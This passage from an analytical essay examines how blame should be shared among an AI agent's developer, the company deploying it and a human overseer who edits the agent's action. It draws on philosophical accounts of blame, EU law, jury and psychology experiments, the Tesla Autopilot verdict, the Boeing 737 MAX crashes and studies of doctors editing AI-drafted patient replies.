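Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Each knows that only one of the ten rifles holds live bullets, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought every rifle was equally likely to be the loaded one, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

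If the overseer thought there was a 2% chance that the account number was wrong, their degree of blame for leaving it alone is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If a warning on the screen should have raised their estimate to 80%, their degree of blame is 0.8 when judged by what they should have believed. Chockler and Halpern note that some legal theories use what people knew and others use what they should have known. The formula doesn't determine which to use, so much of the argument about an overseer's blame is about what they ought to have checked.

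The definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, so they don't measure moral responsibility. However, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that the measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility within groups better than two simpler models did.

An agent and a reviewer may handle thousands of payments together, so a company may care more about their overall record than about any one invoice. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou et al., 2021) studies how to divide blame for poor average performance when several agents make a series of decisions. It concludes that no method is best, because the properties people want in a method conflict with each other.

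Such a conflict can arise with the original invoice, where the agent and the overseer could each have prevented the $6,000 loss alone. If each is blamed for the loss they could have prevented, the blame totals $12,000, twice the actual loss. If the blame has to total $6,000, an even split gives each $3,000, which is less than either could have prevented. The shares need to add up to the loss when a company is dividing a bill, but not when it is deciding where to improve its checks.

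Triantafyllou and colleagues judge agents by outcomes, but they mention that agents could instead be judged by whether they followed a set of rules. Under that standard, a reviewer who carried out every required check would be blameless even if the payment went wrong. A follow-up, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), examines specific events rather than average performance, which is closer to what someone investigating a single lost payment needs.

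### Holding the designer or deployer responsible

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for failures the operator had little power to prevent. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators with misleading instruments overrode an automatic safety system.

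In Elish's view, focusing only on the operator hides the choices of the people who designed the controls, managed the plant and regulated the industry. The company using the payments agent makes similar choices, including how many payments an overseer reviews in an hour and whether the screen shows the supplier's account number on file next to the one the agent entered. A simple automatic comparison of the two numbers might have caught the error more reliably than a tired accountant. The developer may know how often the agent gets such numbers wrong and is in the best position to warn its customers.

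The *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Union's data-protection officials, similarly warns organisations against holding overseers responsible by default when systems fail, and states that they should not become "convenient scapegoats". If someone misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures didn't help. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so it doesn't settle who is liable.

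The paper lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. The paper adds that individual overseers should not be solely responsible for meeting these conditions. Poland's employment service shows how an organisation can undermine them. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could officially change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes.

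This view is most convincing when the company gave the overseer no practical way to check the account number. It also fits the overpayment, because the overseer can get credit for reducing the error while the company is responsible for a process that let the rest through. It is least convincing when an overseer who has enough time and information carelessly enters an out-of-date number. Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, so it doesn't excuse that overseer. The company may still have to pay, because many legal systems make employers liable for employees' mistakes at work, but legal liability doesn't show who deserves the blame.

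### When no one is fully responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a machine does. People normally hold the operator responsible if a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what to expect. Matthias thinks this no longer works when a machine keeps learning, because neither of them can predict what it will do.

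Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't tell it to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was suitable and worked correctly, and that the rover decided partly based on what it had learned after landing. Neither the operator nor the programmer had enough control over the rover to deserve the blame.

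Matthias rejects having a person check each decision as a general way to close this gap. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, no one would need the program. A person also can't supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow.

These objections apply less to the payments agent, because a person looked at this payment before it went out. There is no obvious responsibility gap when the overseer types in an out-of-date number, or leaves a $1,000 overpayment that a glance at the invoice would have revealed. The wrong account number could create a gap if the developer couldn't have predicted the error, the overseer couldn't have seen it, and the company had taken reasonable precautions. If a safety filter makes the edit, there may be no human reviewer, so the question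 becomes whether the people who built and installed the filter are responsible.

A responsibility gap can also open when each person relies on someone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Payments software could have the same problem if its developer assumes reviewers check account numbers and the reviewers assume the software does.

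One answer to Matthias is that relying on something unpredictable is itself a choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. A company that lets a learning agent send money has likewise accepted some risk. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, which would make the choice less free. His argument is more persuasive for exploring Mars than for paying invoices, which companies did before AI.

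Compensation doesn't require finding someone to blame. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through insurance and taxes. That could repay the lost $6,000, but no one would have to explain the error or prevent the next one. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the responsibility gap is really four problems: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility, which means people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. These gaps need different remedies. A log showing who changed each field helps people explain a payment afterwards, while making someone responsible for checking bank details can prevent a loss.

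### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and bring the system to a safe stop.

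Changing part of an output is presumably a way of overriding it, although IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* doesn't discuss partial changes. The article explains that the Act also requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers enough training, authority and support. For certain biometric identifications, two people must verify the result before anyone acts on it.

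These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. An agent that pays suppliers probably won't count as high-risk even then. Article 14 supports the argument that an overseer needs real control, and it makes developers responsible for designing systems that provide it, but it doesn't establish who is liable for a particular loss.

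### Whether changing one part endorses the rest

The overseer who changed the $9,000 and released the payment might seem to have approved everything else in it, just as a manager who corrects one figure in a letter and signs it can't easily disown the others. An edit is also better evidence of attention than a click on "approve", because it shows that the overseer read at least part of the action.

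But an overseer who read the amount may not have checked the account number. The European Union's paper cites an audit which found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of a system for assessing domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. That could reflect well-founded trust or a failure to exercise judgment. The paper also cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. An unchanged field is therefore weak evidence that the overseer judged it correct.

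A person can be responsible for a field they never looked at if checking it was their job. It seems fairest to treat an edit as endorsing the parts of the action that the overseer had the duty, time and information to check. If the overseer's job included checking bank details and the correct account number was on the screen, they share responsibility for sending the $6,000 to the wrong account. If their job was only to approve amounts, the company should answer for having no one check the account number. In either case, the developer may also be responsible for the agent's original error.

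A company can make responsibility clear in advance by requiring separate approval for the amount and the bank details. But a busy reviewer may just tick the extra box without reading. For payments to new accounts, the company could have the overseer enter the account number from the supplier's records before seeing the agent's version, much as some radiologists record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

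## How blame falls in experiments, accidents and courts

The four views of responsibility concern what would be fair when a corrected action goes wrong. Psychologists have measured whom people actually blame when two parties shape one action, and juries and investigators have had to assign blame after accidents involving such actions. Other experiments test how much control a person has over an action they are free to change, which matters to all four views.

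### Two drivers and a pedestrian

In five experiments, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes involving a car with two drivers. The first driver does the driving, while the second watches and can override the first. Either can be a person or a machine. The car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways:

- In a bad intervention, the first driver is on a safe course and the second steers into the pedestrian.
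- In a missed intervention, the first driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second does nothing.

These match two versions of the payments example. The overseer who typed in an out-of-date account number made a bad intervention, and the overseer who left the agent's wrong number alone missed a necessary one.

Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, they also rated how far each driver had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together. After a bad intervention, participants in the first study rated the driver who swerved about 64 points higher than the driver who had done nothing wrong. Whether the swerving driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. This fits the least controversial claim about an overseer's responsibility, that someone who turns a good action into a harmful one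 should answer for it.

After a missed intervention, when both drivers had made a mistake, participants rated the human higher than the machine in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short description of a crash | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. The same, with different comparison cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
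| 4. Description written like a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same, with a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last study is the best guide to public opinion. It found a difference of less than three points out of a hundred, which is much smaller than the early studies suggest, though it is statistically reliable and went the same way in most demographic groups.

The gap arose because people blamed the machine less when a human was involved. In the first study, a machine that filled both roles scored 68 for blame. A machine that drove under a human's supervision scored 57.2, and one that supervised a human scored 53.4, although each machine made the same mistake. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 75.6, compared with 59.5 and 48.5 for machines that shared control. This is evidence for Elish's moral crumple zone. A company that has a person review its payments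 agent's actions may face less blame for the agent's errors, even if the reviewer can't do much about them.

The results give less support to the argument that an overseer is responsible because they had the last chance to prevent the harm. If people reasoned that way, they would have blamed the second driver more for a missed intervention. They blamed the second driver slightly less in the first two studies and slightly more in the third, and the last two studies found no significant difference.

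All the drivers in these experiments either took over completely or did nothing. None reduced the harm without preventing it, so the studies provide no evidence about the overseer who cut a $4,000 overpayment to $1,000. The participants also knew that the crashes were imaginary. Awad and colleagues do not settle why people blame machines less, but suggest that people may be unsure whether a machine counts as an agent.

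A real case followed a similar pattern in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after both its software and its back-up driver failed to brake in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Mock jurors and medical advice

A doctor can accept or replace an AI system's recommendation, much as an overseer can with an agent's action. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults judge such a doctor as jurors might. The AI recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

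Doctors who followed an AI's advice to give the standard treatment were safer from liability than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving the standard treatment did not protect doctors in the same way. Jurors seemed to care both whether the treatment was normal and whether the doctor had followed the advice. An overseer who expects to face such jurors has a reason to approve an agent's proposal, at least when it looks ordinary.

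In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI system had spotted the problem than if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

These findings support holding overseers responsible when they set aside better information. They also show how much blame depends on the record. In the payments example, a log with the agent's correct account number next to the overseer's wrong one would probably count heavily against the overseer. Information about how often the agent gets such numbers wrong might make people more forgiving. The findings may not carry over to real trials, though, because mock jurors usually read a short summary alone, while real jurors hear weeks of evidence and argue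 with each other.

### A foot on the accelerator

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a real partial override. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering, so in effect he edited the system's action by changing only the speed.

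McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before the trial, sets out many facts that count against McGee. He accepted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on, and that he knew the car would not stop for stop signs. If he had been watching, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed a warning that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The two sides agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five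 seconds.

Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on country roads like this one. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, including one on that trip. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

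The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also turned off the automatic emergency brakes. McGee, the driver, testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle when Autopilot was on. He may have believed that he was changing only the speed. People who change one part of a machine's action may not know how that affects the rest.

### One third of the fault

Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because no car on sale would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that punishing manufacturers for this would discourage them from offering such features. Tesla's argument is close to the view that whoever overrides a machine is responsible for the result.

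The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, that it should have monitored the driver's attention better, and that the car should have braked for an obstacle outside its lane. Their experts conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before trial. The claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings went to the jury.

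CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the sums that Tesla owes, which are calculated from the full compensation shown in the middle column.

| | Full compensation | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
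| Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | Not applicable | $200 million |
| Total | About $129 million | About $242.6 million |

The compensation follows the view that responsibility should reflect each party's contribution, but Chockler and Halpern's formula would not explain the 67 to 33 split. If either an attentive driver or a better-designed car could have prevented the crash alone, the formula would give both parties a degree of responsibility of 1.

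The jury imposed punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on Tesla alone. This supports holding the designer responsible. The jury assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, but Tesla owed nearly twice the full compensation for both victims.

Awad and colleagues had predicted that juries would be too easy on manufacturers when the driver and the car both made mistakes. The 67% for McGee is consistent with people blaming the human more, but the $200 million is hard to reconcile with a reluctance to blame carmakers. The Miami jurors heard far more about how Tesla had designed and promoted its product than a volunteer learns from a paragraph about a crash. This is also only one case, and Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot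 crash. The driver in that case had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders with no control over the car, which may have made their claim more sympathetic.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. The case then moved to a federal appeals court. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July 2026 to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

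The size of such a limit depends on how the jury divided the fault. Tesla argues that punitive damages should be limited to three times the $42.6 million in compensation that it owes, which would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million. A limit of three times the full $129 million in compensation would be $387 million, so it would not reduce the punitive damages.

### Software that kept changing the pilots' trim

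In the Boeing 737 MAX, software corrected the pilots' control of the aircraft. Pilots trim an aircraft by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose stays at the angle they want without constant pressure on the controls. Boeing added a program called MCAS that could move the stabiliser to push the nose down if it rose too far. Because MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, a sensor failure could make it push the nose down in level flight. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS could start again about five seconds after they released it.

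In October 2018, the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure in March 2019, killing another 157.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. Several concerned design, including the dependence on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly and correctly pilots would respond. The committee also found that the manuals and training left out MCAS, so the crew did not know what was moving the stabiliser. Other factors included a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, the airline's incomplete record of problems on the previous flight, and poor coordination between the pilots during the emergency.

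The crew of that previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. This somewhat supports the view that the pilots of Flight 610 could have saved the aircraft. But the earlier crew had help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and a design that is safe only when the crew guesses the right response to an unexplained fault places too much responsibility on them.

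Investigators also disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 concentrated on MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report neglected how the crew handled the emergency.

A US House committee put most of the blame on organisations in 2020. It criticised Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and the Federal Aviation Administration's weak oversight. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the regulator. A jury acquitted a former Boeing chief technical pilot of related fraud charges in 2022.

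Together, the official findings support assigning the largest share of the blame to the designer and smaller shares to several others. They also show that being able to reverse a correction gives little control if the software keeps repeating it. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can never push so hard that the pilots can't overcome it by pulling back.

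### What doctors keep when they edit a draft

Unlike a pilot fighting a machine, an editor working on a plausible draft may not know that something is wrong. Many hospitals now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor can edit each draft before sending it. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, tested how far the doctor's judgement determines what the patient reads.

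Six cancer specialists each answered 26 invented patient messages in their own words, then edited GPT-4's draft replies to the same messages until they were fit to send. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160.

The edited replies also followed the drafts in content. The researchers recorded which kinds of advice each reply contained, such as telling the patient to come in or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts, but they differed sharply from what the doctors had written alone. The drafts included more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, and less direct instruction about what the patient or the doctor should do next. Agreement between doctors, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for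 the edited ones.

Some of this may be an improvement. A doctor short of time might gladly send a fuller explanation written by someone else, and more consistent advice could be good for patients. The doctors thought the drafts made them more efficient in 76.9% of cases. But they judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 7.1% of cases and death in one case, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors sometimes adopted the model's assessment when they should have used the model only to phrase their own.

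In the experiment, doctors could change any part of the draft, but it still largely determined what kind of advice the patient received. This is a reason to doubt that a person who edits an action is its main author. It also supports giving the developer and the hospital a share of responsibility for the content, even after a doctor has approved it. The evidence is limited, because the experiment had only six doctors and they always wrote their own replies first.

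### Errors that survive an edit

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated exercise, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. They planted serious errors in four of the drafts, such as outdated vaccine guidance and a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot. Another draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

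At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty message unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

These figures are also relevant to whether changing one part of an action endorses the rest. For each error, at least 13 of the 20 doctors sent a message that still contained it, but at most nine left the draft unedited. So at least four doctors per error changed something in the message and kept the mistake, like the overseer who corrected the payment's amount but released it with the wrong account number.

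The findings support holding both the doctor and the organisation responsible. Recognising a diabetic emergency is part of a doctor's job, and the doctors who missed it had the information in front of them. But a hospital that relies on doctors to check drafts should expect many of those checks to fail, especially if most drafts are good and reviewers get used to approving them.

### How clinicians use drafts at work

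Participants in these experiments had to deal with every draft, but clinicians at work can ignore drafts, and many do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, published in 2025, found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received over about ten months. In the Dutch study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 replies, but only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

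People's edits at work also seem more substantial. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies in primary care. Doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In the study's examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but substantively changed the rest. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations at Dartmouth, drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to doctors' work.

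These clinicians had more control than the doctors in the experiments, because they could easily start from a blank page and often did. That strengthens the case for holding them responsible for what they send. However, the studies measure how much text people changed, not whether they corrected the errors that mattered. Clinicians probably also keep the drafts that look best, and hidden mistakes may be hardest to notice in those.

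Software can also assign responsibility before anyone has exercised control. A sample draft in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* already ended with a line stating that a named person had "reviewed and edited" the message. If a doctor sent such a draft unchanged, the statement would be false, and it would direct any complaint from the patient to the doctor.

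### Feeling in control

People who edit a machine's work may misjudge how much they control. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing something through one's own actions. Psychologists can measure it indirectly, because people tend to perceive the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they chose the action themselves.

Berberian and colleagues (2012) used this measure in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, in which participants steered a simulated aircraft around obstacles with different amounts of automation. As the automation took over more of the task, the indirect measure fell and participants rated their own control lower.

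Help from a computer can make people feel either more or less in control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people move a dot to a target by pressing keys. Participants felt more in control when the computer ignored key presses that would have sent the dot the wrong way, even though it was carrying out fewer of their commands. By contrast, people who steered Javdani and colleagues' robot arm felt less in control when it helped them more. One possible explanation is that the robot arm sometimes took a path the person didn't want, while the dot went where participants wanted it to go.

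If a good result can make people feel in control, an overseer's feeling of control is weak evidence that they had it. The doctors who trusted the drafts and missed the errors in them may have had a similar illusion. A company therefore can't show that its reviewers are in control by asking them. It would learn more by planting a few wrong account numbers and counting how many the reviewers miss, as Biro and colleagues did with errors in the drafts.

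### Why verdicts don't settle who ought to be blamed

The way people and juries assign blame is not necessarily fair or good for safety. Awad and colleagues treat the extra blame for humans as a bias that regulators may need to correct. They point out that before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability when a car's occupants were hurt in a crash, because people blamed drivers for crashes. Regulation then established that manufacturers should design cars to protect the people inside.

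Habits of blame also change how people behave. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers could learn not to correct a machine's mistake, so that the machine gets the blame if they crash. The mock-jury results suggest that doctors may face a similar temptation, because they may be safer from blame if they follow ordinary advice than if they overrule it. These incentives are a reason not to hold overseers responsible for everything they change, even if most jurors would be inclined to.

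Evidence about what people can control bears more directly on fairness than evidence about whom others blame. Most people accept that it is unfair to blame someone for failing to do what they could not reasonably have done. If careful reviewers given enough time still miss most errors of a certain kind, a company that relies on review alone to catch those errors can't fairly put all the blame on the reviewer.
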